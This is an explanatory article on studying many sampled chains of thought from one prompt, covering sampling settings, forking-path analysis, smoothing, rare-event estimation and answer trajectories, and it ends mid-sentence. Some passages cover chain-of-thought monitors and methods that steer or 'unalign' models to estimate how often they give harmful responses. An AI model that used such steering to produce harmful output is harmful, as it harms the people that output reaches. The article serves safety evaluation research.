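# Global chain-of-thought analysis: describing the many lines of reasoning a model may follow from one prompt

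## From one chain of thought to the whole distribution

Global chain-of-thought analysis is the study of the many lines of reasoning that a language model may write in response to a single prompt. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given the same prompt twice, a reasoning model usually writes two different chains and sometimes reaches two different answers. Researchers collect many chains, look for steps and strategies that recur across them, and measure how each one relates to the final answer or decision. The work is part of interpretability research, which tries to explain why an AI system produces the output it does. It matters most where a model makes decisions. For example, an employer who uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know what it tends to do, and a single run is a poor guide to that.

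### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token affects the input to every later step, so two runs that differ by one early token can differ for the rest of the text. A trace is one chain of thought sampled in this way, together with its final answer.

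Whoever runs the model controls how random the draws are. The main setting, temperature, divides the scores before they become probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and in principle it then writes the same trace every time. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

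These settings change what a study finds. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, ran sixteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Raising the temperature left the models with more candidate answers and made them settle on one later, while its effect on accuracy varied by model. So results from traces sampled at temperature 0.7 may not hold at 1.

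### The trace distribution

Let q stand for the prompt, c for a chain of thought and a for a final answer. The trace distribution, p(c, a | q), gives the probability that the model, on receiving q, writes exactly the chain c and then the answer a. It splits into two factors, one for the chain and one for the answer that follows it:

p(c, a | q) = p(c | q) × p(a | q, c)

The factor p(c | q) is a product with one term for each token in the chain, and each term depends on all the tokens before it. Summing p(c, a | q) over every chain that could lead to the answer a gives p(a | q), the overall answer distribution. For an arithmetic problem, this might be 66% for "12" and 34% for "18".

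The same sum works partway through a trace. A prefix is the prompt plus the opening part of a trace, up to some chosen token k. The answer distribution given that prefix is

p_k(a) = Σ p(r | q, c₁…c_k) × p(a | q, c₁…c_k, r)

where the sum runs over every possible continuation r of the chain. In words, p_k(a) is the share of continuations that end in a, with each continuation weighted by its probability. At k = 0 the model has written nothing yet, and p₀ is simply the overall answer distribution.

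These distributions are too large to list in full. OpenAI tells users to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Even if a chain had two plausible tokens at only 100 positions, and no choice anywhere else, it would have 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. The probability of any one chain is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but it is tiny and gives almost no information about the sum.

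Researchers therefore estimate the distribution by running the model many times and counting the outcomes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew 16 continuations from each prefix and took the share that ended in each answer. An estimate from 16 samples can change only in steps of 6.25 percentage points, and if the true probability is 66%, its standard error is about 12 points. Even estimates this rough take a lot of computation. The team repeated the procedure every 16 tokens along chains of up to 600 tokens, so one long chain could require more than 600 continuations.

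### Voting on answers

Researchers commonly sampled many chains before anyone tried to describe the whole set. The best-known early method is self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced to raise accuracy. The usual procedure at the time was to take one chain by greedy decoding. With it, PaLM-540B, a large Google model, solved 56.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains per question at temperature 0.7 and chose the most frequent final answer, which raised accuracy to 74.4%.

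Their explanation was that correct chains, however different, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty chains go wrong in different ways, so their votes are split among different answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the chain, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%, almost the same as the plain count. The model had given nearly equal probabilities to all its chains, including the wrong ones, so the weights carried little information.

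Self-consistency has since become a standard tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the statistics behind it as the foundation of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on a question to improve the answer. If a model is right more than half the time, the majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of chains grows. A model that is right 30% of the time can still get the correct answer by vote, provided that its wrong answers are diverse. But if the other 70% of chains all give the same wrong answer, adding more chains makes the vote more likely to be wrong. The guide's broader statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of chains fits the average over GSM8K but not questions like this.

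Voting samples chains from the trace distribution to estimate which answer has the largest p(a | q). It counts only the chains' final answers, so 40 chains that reach "12" add 40 votes whether they used one method or five.

### Three kinds of study

Studies that do keep the chains differ in how much of the distribution they look at.

Users *read one trace* when they check a model's working, and automated monitors do the same when they scan a chain for signs of misbehaviour. This takes little effort and is enough to catch a simple arithmetic mistake. But it cannot show how typical the trace is or whether a given sentence affected the answer, which is why Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, consider a single trace an inadequate basis for causal claims.

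*Resampling from points within one trace* addresses the second of these gaps. The researcher keeps a prefix, lets the model write new continuations from it, and records the answers. Doing this before and after a sentence shows how far that sentence moved the answer distribution. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used partial chains to find which parts of a solution to competition mathematics problems contribute to the final answer. Progress was often uneven. Some stretches were tangents that made a correct answer less likely, some short passages raised the chances sharply for reasons that were hard to interpret, and some correct answers were lucky guesses with no relevant justification before them. Because every prefix comes from the same trace, a route that the model abandons in its first sentence will rarely appear in continuations from its fiftieth.

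*Collecting many independent traces* means running the model from the bare prompt hundreds of times or more. This shows which strategies the model uses, how often it uses them, and how accurate it is with each. But these results are only associations, so a strategy that accompanies wrong answers may not cause them. Some researchers combine the approaches by collecting several hundred traces and resampling each one a few times.

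### A worked example

Suppose that a model has two strategies for a certain algebra problem, and that the problem has one tempting wrong answer. Strategy A appears in 60% of traces and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Strategy B appears in the other 40% and gives the right answer 30% of the time. Multiplying these out gives the share of traces of each type:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | All traces |
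|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| Strategy B | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Both | 66% | 34% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 66%. Researchers often measure how varied a model's strategies are with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. Here H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.673. Raising e to this power gives the effective number of strategies, exp(0.673) ≈ 1.96, so the model behaves almost as if it had two equally common strategies. With a split of 90% to 10%, the effective number would be only 1.38.

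Someone who reads a single trace will most likely (54% of the time) see strategy A succeed and have no reason to suspect that strategy B exists. In 12% of cases, the reader will see B succeed and may well conclude that it is a sound method, although it fails seven times in ten. A wrong answer will usually come from B, which accounts for 82% of errors, but the reader can't tell from one failure whether the method is unreliable. Voting would also hide B's unreliability, because a strict majority of 40 traces would be right about 97% of the time.

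The table doesn't show whether the model would reach 90% accuracy if it always used strategy A. Traces that use A may tend to open with a careful restatement of the problem, and the restatement, rather than the strategy, may explain their accuracy. A researcher could test this by fixing one opening, letting the model continue from it many times, and comparing the accuracy of the continuations that use A with those that use B.

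### Measuring differences between distributions and between texts

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are but not which answer is more likely, so a split of 80% for "12" and 20% for "18" has the same entropy as the reverse. *Total variation distance* measures how much two answer distributions differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each answer, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. After strategy A the answers split 90% to 10%, and after strategy B they split 30% to 70%, so the distance is 0.6.

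*KL divergence*, Σ p ln(p/q), measures how badly q predicts outcomes drawn from p, where p and q are now the two distributions being compared. Its value depends on their order. It is 0.157 from strategy A's distribution to the overall one, and 0.211 in the other direction. It is infinite if any answer that is possible under p has zero probability under q. This happens easily in small samples, and a common remedy is to add a small amount to every count.

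The strategies in the algebra example were already labelled. In real traces, someone has to decide whether "factor the quadratic" and "find two numbers that add to five and multiply to six" are the same step. One common tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists by the angle between them. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and values near 0 mean they have little in common. *Clustering* then groups texts whose embeddings are close together. Alternatively, a researcher can use a *language-model judge*, a second model given written instructions for deciding whether two steps match or which category a response belongs to.

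Any count of "strategies" or "steps" depends on the grouping method as well as the model. Two sentences that differ only in the word "not" can have very similar embeddings, and a judge can misinterpret a step or apply its categories inconsistently. The choice of threshold also affects the count. Macar and colleagues counted a resampled sentence as different in meaning when its cosine similarity to the original fell below the median. A median cut-off labels about half of the pairs used to compute it as different, even if all the pairs are very similar.

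### Who can see the traces

Voting needs only final answers, so it works with any model. Grouping steps requires the raw text of the chains, and resampling also requires a model that will continue from a prefix the researcher supplies. As of late 2026, the leading American companies withhold the raw text from users of their main models.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get only a summary written by a different model and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also reject requests that supply the beginning of the response, and the newest ones reject changes to temperature and top-p. OpenAI also offers only summaries and encrypted reasoning for its models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and from version 6.2 it discards the encrypted reasoning if a user has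 edited the conversation before it. Google returns summaries and encrypted "thought signatures" for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. Summaries are a poor substitute for raw chains of thought in this kind of research, because the summariser may describe the same reasoning in different words or leave out a real difference between two chains.

The Chinese company DeepSeek does return the chain of thought. But according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation for its V4 models, temperature and top-p have no effect while the model reasons, and the service ignores reasoning sent back from earlier turns unless the model used a tool. A client library on pkg.go.dev lists prefix completion as a feature of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but that does not establish that a user can restart the model partway through a chain of thought.

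Open weights avoid most of these obstacles. A researcher who runs the model can read every token, set the temperature, and continue from any prefix. NVIDIA hosts V4 Flash on its own servers with adjustable temperature and top-p, and returns the reasoning text. Developers who run OpenAI's open-weight model get the raw chain of thought, unlike those who use the company's hosted models, as OpenAI explains in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Researchers outside the AI labs therefore have to rely mainly on open-weight models to study whole trace distributions. The best of these models are some months behind the strongest public systems, and for now only the developers of the stronger systems can directly check whether the same patterns hold in them.

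## Multiple-choice questions: where answers fork, and how many samples are needed

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient place to start because the outcome of each trace is easy to record as one of the listed options or no answer. When researchers resample from different points along a trace and plot the distribution of answers, a sudden jump may be a forking point, where the next few words largely settle the answer, or it may be sampling noise. It takes many continuations to tell which.

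### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to test the hypothesis that, at certain positions, replacing a single token with another that the model might well have written leads to a very different outcome. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state will probably answer Queen Elizabeth if it first writes "The current year is 2021", and King Charles if it writes "2024" instead. The researchers expected forks at words like these, but they also looked for them at words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning.

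Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has four steps:

1. Run the model once with greedy decoding to get a base trace, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position.
2. At each position, list the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
3. For each listed token, keep the base trace up to that position, add the token, and sample 30 continuations.
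4. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation.

The answer distribution at position t is then an average over the listed tokens:

o_t(a) = Σ p(w) × o_t,w(a)

Here p(w) is the model's probability for token w, rescaled so that the listed tokens add up to 1, and o_t,w(a) is the share of continuations after w that end in answer a. Suppose the next token is "metal" with probability 0.7 and "gas" with probability 0.3, and that 90% of continuations end in A after "metal" but 20% after "gas". The probability of A at this position is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Once the next token is chosen, it becomes either 0.9 or 0.2, so this is a forking point. Each token has 30 continuations, so without weighting by p(w), "gas" would count as much as "metal" and the estimate would be 0.55.

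The 2024 paper also describes weighting each continuation by its probability. This shouldn't be necessary for random samples, because likely continuations already turn up more often.

The method becomes expensive for long traces because they need more continuations and each continuation is longer. A base trace of 200 tokens, with an average of 1.5 plausible tokens per position and 30 continuations for each, requires 200 × 1.5 × 30 = 9,000 continuations. If each continuation averages about 100 tokens, the total is 900,000 tokens. Bigelow and colleagues report a similar figure of a million tokens per base trace, which cost them about $2. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 2.25 billion tokens.

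### Forks in GPT-3.5

The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. To find forks, they plotted how far the answer distribution at each position was from the distribution at the start. They then fitted a statistical model that divides the curve into straight segments separated by abrupt breaks, and counted the questions with at least one break.

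They also estimated a survival rate, the probability that the model completes a trace without choosing a token that would greatly change the answer distribution. With two possible answers, their threshold for a large change is a shift of about 42 percentage points. Small risks add up over a trace. If each of 200 positions has a 1% chance of such a token, the survival rate is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

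| Task | What the model has to do | Questions with a fork | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematics problems without options | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
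| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an actress. Up to token 34, its most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. In the base trace, the model then wrote that Mia Sara was the actress born on 19 June 1972, which is false, and Mia Sara became the answer in nearly all samples. Measuring the model's confidence at the end of the trace would therefore have given nearly 100% for the wrong answer. In a GSM8K problem, the fork was at a much less obvious token. The most likely answer, wrong in both cases, was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

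Some forks have little to do with reasoning. In LastLetter, which had the most forks, the distribution over answers often stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the answer, so a jump there shows only that the answer has appeared in the text.

The survival rates are harder to interpret. CoinFlip had no forks but a survival rate of only 0.20, and across all questions the two measures were almost uncorrelated. Both CoinFlip results could be true if many alternative tokens, each with a low probability, would have changed the answer. But the paper's survival formula does not match its written definition. The fork counts have a weakness too, because the statistical model tended to find breaks in nearly flat curves and the researchers adjusted its noise setting by hand to compensate.

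Token probabilities alone don't reveal the forks, though it would save a lot of computation if they did. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relationship between a token's probability and the probability of a fork there. Entropy is also a poor guide. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely, so entropy is high, but the choice barely affects the meaning. The model's internal state may be more useful. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues found a clear correlation between a model's uncertainty at different tokens and how easily they could steer it by changing its hidden activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

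### How much of a jump is noise?

Each estimate in these analyses is a proportion. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), so at p = 0.5 it is 0.11 for 20 samples and 0.035 for 200. Random errors partly cancel out, so the typical error in a count grows as √n, and dividing by n to get a proportion leaves an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples.

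These errors are large compared with the jumps that researchers want to find. If the true probability of A is 50% at two neighbouring positions, estimates from 20 samples at each will differ by 10 percentage points or more 64% of the time. With 200 samples at each, this happens only 5% of the time, but a 200-token trace has 199 neighbouring pairs, so about ten would still show a false jump of that size.

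In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured the noise and looked for a way to reduce it with less compute. They used two open-weight 8-billion-parameter models and tinyMMLU, a set of 100 questions chosen to represent the full MMLU benchmark. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every sentence, because it is a reasoning model that writes longer traces. At each point they drew S = 200 continuations per plausible next token. The dataset contains 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million for each question and model. For two questions, they increased S to as many as 1,000.

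With this many samples, most of the small jumps disappeared. The answer distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and changed suddenly at a few forking points. The 2024 paper called GPT-3.5's uncertainty "chaotic" based on 30 samples per token, and some of that apparent chaos was probably sampling noise.

To check how the noise depends on S, the team divided the continuations into separate groups and measured the total variation distance between the groups' estimates. If noise falls as 1/√S, a log-log plot of this distance against S is a straight line with a slope of −0.5. The measured slope was −0.490 on the two questions with 1,000 samples. On the full dataset it was −0.476 for Llama and −0.484 for DeepSeek, although an appendix gives −0.477 and −0.458. At a slope of −0.48, halving the noise takes 4.2 times as many samples instead of 4. The continuations behave very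 nearly like independent draws from a fixed distribution, as the theory assumes.

### Smoothing between forks

In a flat stretch, neighbouring positions have nearly the same answer distribution, so a researcher can combine their samples. Combining ten positions with 20 continuations each gives 200 samples, which lowers the standard error from 0.11 to 0.035 without further sampling. Combining samples across a fork, however, gives an estimate that is wrong on both sides. If A has a probability of 90% before the fork and 30% after it, the average is 60%.

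The smoothing model in *Forking Fast* therefore first uses change-point detection to find forks. The PELT algorithm searches for the best way to cut the trace into segments. It scores each set of cuts by how well one constant answer distribution per segment explains the counts, and subtracts a penalty for each cut to avoid cutting at every small fluctuation.

Next, the model pools the counts within each segment. The estimate at each position is a weighted average, with weights that follow a bell-shaped curve so that nearby positions count more. This allows for slow drift within a segment. Positions beyond a cut get no weight. The pooled counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1.

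Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty and the width of the bell curve, which both affect the result. With S = 20, it divides the continuations at each position into five groups of four, fits a curve to 16 continuations, and tests how well that curve predicts the other four. The settings that predict best are kept. This requires only the S = 20 data, not a high-sample reference.

The table below shows how many times more samples the raw estimates would need to match the accuracy of the smoothed ones.

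| | S = 5 | S = 30 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, every token | 22.1 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, every fourth token | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, by sentence | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Smoothing helps most when samples are scarce and the sampled points are close together. In one example, smoothed data with S = 20 at every second token recovered the same forks as S = 1,000 at every token, with 1% of the samples. Overall, the team estimates that smoothing reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 15 within flat segments, and about 4 if the forks must stay equally accurate.

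Resampling only at every Nth token also reduces compute. With total compute fixed, wider spacing made the raw estimates more accurate on average, but this advantage disappeared after smoothing. Wide spacing is especially harmful near forks. At S = 30, the error near forks rose from 0.067 with N = 4 to 0.094 with N = 8 and 0.159 with N = 16. It levelled off beyond N = 16 because the analysis missed the forks altogether.

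Smoothing works worst at the largest forks. It improved accuracy around forks where the answer distribution moved by at least 0.10 between neighbouring points, but the benefit faded at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20 smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data. Even the gain at 0.10 may be partly an artefact of noise in the reference data. Two estimates at S = 200 typically differ by about 0.045 through noise alone, so some of the smaller forks may not be real.

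Average accuracy hides this problem because most positions are far from a fork. When the team removed the search for forks and kept only the pooling, the model retained 93–96% of its overall improvement but blurred the forks. In one DeepSeek example, the error rose from 0.009 to 0.272.

The model's uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. On the development questions, its 90% credible intervals contained the true value only 48–64% of the time. This is probably because pooling treats samples from neighbouring positions as if they came from exactly the same distribution, which makes the intervals too narrow. The team recommends using only the point estimates.

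The savings may not carry over to long reasoning traces, because the study's continuations had at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. An autonomous AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

### The chance of missing a rare line of reasoning

Forking Paths Analysis follows one base trace, so researchers still have to sample from the bare prompt to find reasoning that starts differently, and they can easily miss rare lines of reasoning. A line with frequency r appears at least once in n traces with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 64, this is 47%. Researchers need 299 traces for a 95% chance of seeing a line with 1% frequency at least once, and about 10,000 to measure its frequency with a standard error of a tenth of the true value.

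A model may still follow a line of reasoning that appears in none of 1,000 sampled traces. If the model follows it at a rate r, the chance of missing it in every trace is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 0.3%. That is the 95% upper bound on r, and for other large samples of n traces the bound is roughly 3/n. If a company ran the prompt a million times, the model could still produce this reasoning about 3,000 times.

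These calculations apply to one specified line of reasoning. The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined probability of all types that have not yet appeared. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fell into six groups, three of which contained a single answer, so the estimated probability of a new kind of answer is 3/15, or 20%.

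With so few samples, one more or one fewer singleton would change this estimate by almost 7 percentage points. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves unstable estimates towards 50%, but here it only raises the estimate from 20% to 20.4%. A general error bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) allows, at 95% confidence, an error of 16 percentage points with 1,000 samples and 5 points with 10,000. With 15 samples, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

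The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how traces are grouped. If every trace counts as its own type because the wording differs, the estimate is 100% however many traces there are. With broader groups, new types become rarer as sampling continues. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, repeating a set of mathematics runs raised the number of distinct strategies from 144 to 167, and a further repeat raised it to 177. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates how fast the unseen probability is shrinking, which could help a researcher decide whether to collect more samples.

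### Estimating a rare output directly

Several studies from 2026 estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by plain sampling. Some concern rare inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), for example, is motivated by models that produce highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of inputs. When the prompt is fixed, the rarity comes only from the random choice of tokens.

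*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful response to 74%. A second model judged whether each response was harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one "harmful" response for 63% of requests.

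The team used importance sampling to avoid such large samples. They altered the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 10% in the altered one. Plain sampling would probably produce no examples in 500 tries. The altered model would produce about 50, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. In their tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

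In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead of its activations. For simple events such as the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

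Importance sampling becomes harder as texts get longer, which is a serious obstacle for chains of thought. Each weight is a product with one ratio per token, so if every ratio is 1% too high, the weight of a 1,000-token text is about 21,000 times too high.

Other methods sample only from the original model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a completion short, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme cases. They repeat this many times, then correct their estimates for this bias. For a small model that writes children's stories, they estimated how often it produces very hard-to-read text, down to frequencies far lower than 4.2 million ordinary samples could detect. In the extreme tail, doubling the length of the run changed some estimates by almost their full value, so only the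 order of magnitude is reliable there. Yang and colleagues tested this method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and it found none of them.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) run many continuations in parallel and pause them at regular intervals. At each pause, they copy prefixes that seem likely to lead to the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For a toxic story ending with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that grouped prefixes only by how toxic the text already was needed 2.6 times as many as plain sampling. They report errors of 1–4% for their best versions, but the reference value is itself uncertain by about 28% because it comes from only about 13 toxic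 endings in a million samples.

All four methods require the researcher to define the rare event in advance, so they cannot discover an unknown line of reasoning. None of the four teams tested its method on the long chains of thought of reasoning models. Liu and colleagues' method has a practical advantage for that purpose because its weighted samples stay valid if the definition of the event changes. A researcher could therefore revise the categories after reading some traces without sampling again.

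## How support moves between answers during reasoning

Instead of looking only for forking points, some researchers follow the answer distribution through the whole trace, to see which answers gain support, which lose it, and when the model settles. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call this record an answer-distribution trajectory. It is the sequence

(p₀, p₁, …, p_K)

where p_k is the answer distribution after k tokens of the chain, and K is the length of the chain. In practice they estimated it at checkpoints 16 tokens apart.

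### Traces that look alike by entropy

Many earlier studies followed only the entropy of the distribution. Take a problem with two plausible answers, "12" and "18", and suppose that a researcher estimates the answer distribution at the start, middle and end of three traces:

| | Steady trace | Switching trace | Returning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "12" | 90%, 90%, 90% | 90%, 10%, 10% | 90%, 10%, 90% |
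| Entropy at each point | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Effective number of answers | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Changes of leader | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Returns to an earlier leader | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Path length, V | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Evenness, PR | undefined | 0.5 | 1 |
| Directness, R | undefined | 1 | 0 |
| Commitment time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish these traces. The final distribution separates the switching trace from the other two, but it doesn't separate the steady trace from the returning one. The remaining rows separate those two. They come from the four groups of measures that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use.

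Exploration is the effective number of answers, exp(H(p_k)), averaged over the checkpoints. Revision covers changes of leader and returns. The leader is the most probable answer, or the set of answers tied for most probable.

Motion starts from the total variation distance between neighbouring checkpoints, J_k = TV(p_k, p_k₊₁). Adding these up gives the path length, V = Σ J_k. Evenness is

PR = (Σ J_k)² / (M × Σ J_k²)

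where M is the number of intervals between checkpoints. It equals 1 if every interval has the same amount of movement and 1/M if all the movement happens in one. Directness, R = TV(p₀, p_K) / V, compares the distance between the first and last distributions with the length of the path between them. The returning trace ends where it began, so its directness is zero.

Commitment time is the earliest point, measured as a fraction of the trace, from which one answer's probability stays at or above 80% until the end. It is undefined if no answer has a probability of at least 80% at the end.

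### Ways to succeed and fail

None of these measures depends on which answer is correct. Adding that information, and the answer that the model actually gave, sorts traces into eight types:

| Type | Correct answer leads at the start? | In between | At the end? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Yes | Always leads | Yes | Right |
| Detour success | Yes | Loses the lead for a time | Yes | Right |
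| Rescue | No | Gains the lead | Yes | Right |
| Fragile success | Either | Either | No | Right |
| Never discovered | No | Never leads | No | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | No | Leads for a time | No | Wrong |
| Escape | Yes | Loses the lead | No | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | Either | Either | Yes | Wrong |

If "12" is correct and each model gives its most probable answer, the steady trace is a stable success, the switching trace is an escape, and the returning trace is a detour success. If "18" is correct instead, the same traces are, in order, a "never discovered" case, a rescue, and a failed rescue. Fragile successes and stochastic misses occur when the model gives an answer other than its most probable one.

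Escapes and failed rescues are cases of overthinking, in which a model would probably have done better to stop earlier. Stopping earlier would not help with a problem that the model never discovers, so that kind of problem needs a different remedy.

### Sixteen models on four benchmarks

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied these measures to models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems, simpler arithmetic, multiple-choice science questions and competition algebra. Models with similar accuracy often had very different mixtures of the eight types. Traces with similar entropy profiles also differed in which answer had the most support, but this comparison paired traces from different models, which may simply tend towards different answers.

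Most of the variation was between traces from the same model on the same benchmark. Based on the reported variances, this share was about 50% for path length per checkpoint, 64% for commitment time, 66% for the effective number of answers and 88% for returns. Knowing the model and the benchmark therefore gives only a rough idea of how a given trace will develop.

The team attributes this variation to individual traces, but they sampled only one trace per question, so the variation also includes differences between easy and hard questions. To measure how much traces vary on the same question, they would have needed several traces for each.

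Sampling noise also adds to the variation. If two answers each keep a true probability of exactly 50%, the apparent leader will still change at about 64% of checkpoints with 16 continuations each, counting changes into or out of a tie. The path length will grow by an average of 0.14 per checkpoint.

The most accurate quarter of the model–benchmark pairs averaged 78.8% accuracy with chains of 240 tokens. Compared with other models on the same benchmark, they had fewer plausible answers, switched between leading answers less often and committed to an answer earlier. The quarter with the shortest chains showed the opposite pattern, averaging 56 tokens and only 18.6% accuracy. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that different profiles suit different objectives, accuracy in one case and efficiency in the other, but chains with such low accuracy are a poor example of efficiency. The short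 chains also have only about four intervals between checkpoints, compared with 15 for a chain of 240 tokens, so the same total movement looks nearly four times as large per interval.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, had the clearest effect. In six pairs of models, the tuned versions generally considered fewer answers, shifted between them less, settled on one earlier and were more accurate. Larger models also tended this way, but less strongly. All chains were limited to 600 tokens, which probably cut off many traces from the only model in the study trained specifically for reasoning.

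### Where the model is heading and what it would answer now

Resampling shows which answer the reasoning is likely to reach, but not whether the model could already give that answer. A model that multiplies reliably when it writes out the steps will reach 1,776 for 37 × 48 in nearly every continuation, so p₀ already puts almost all its probability on 1,776. The same model may well get the product wrong if it has to answer before writing anything.

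Other researchers measure this immediate answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a procedure that cuts the chain after each step, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and immediately samples a final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead read the scores the model gives possible answers after each step. Models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

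The two approaches can therefore give very different commitment times for the same trace. In the multiplication example, resampling places commitment at the first token, while a forced answer may not settle until the model has added the partial products.

### The advantage of a step

Researchers can also use a trajectory to score each step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem in which a model wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and later whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. Although the two sentences look equally important, the first did not change the chance of the final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

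Their measure of importance, advantage, comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding good outcomes. For a chosen target answer, let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches the target from the prefix s, and let Q(s, a) be the probability after it also writes step a. The advantage of the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The target can be the correct answer or the answer the trace reached. Du and colleagues call the second version self-advantage and use it for most of their results. Unlike KL divergence, advantage has a sign, so it distinguishes a step towards the target from a step away from it.

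Over all the steps that the model might have written at a given point, weighted by their probabilities, the average advantage is exactly zero. If π(a | s) is the probability of writing step a next, then

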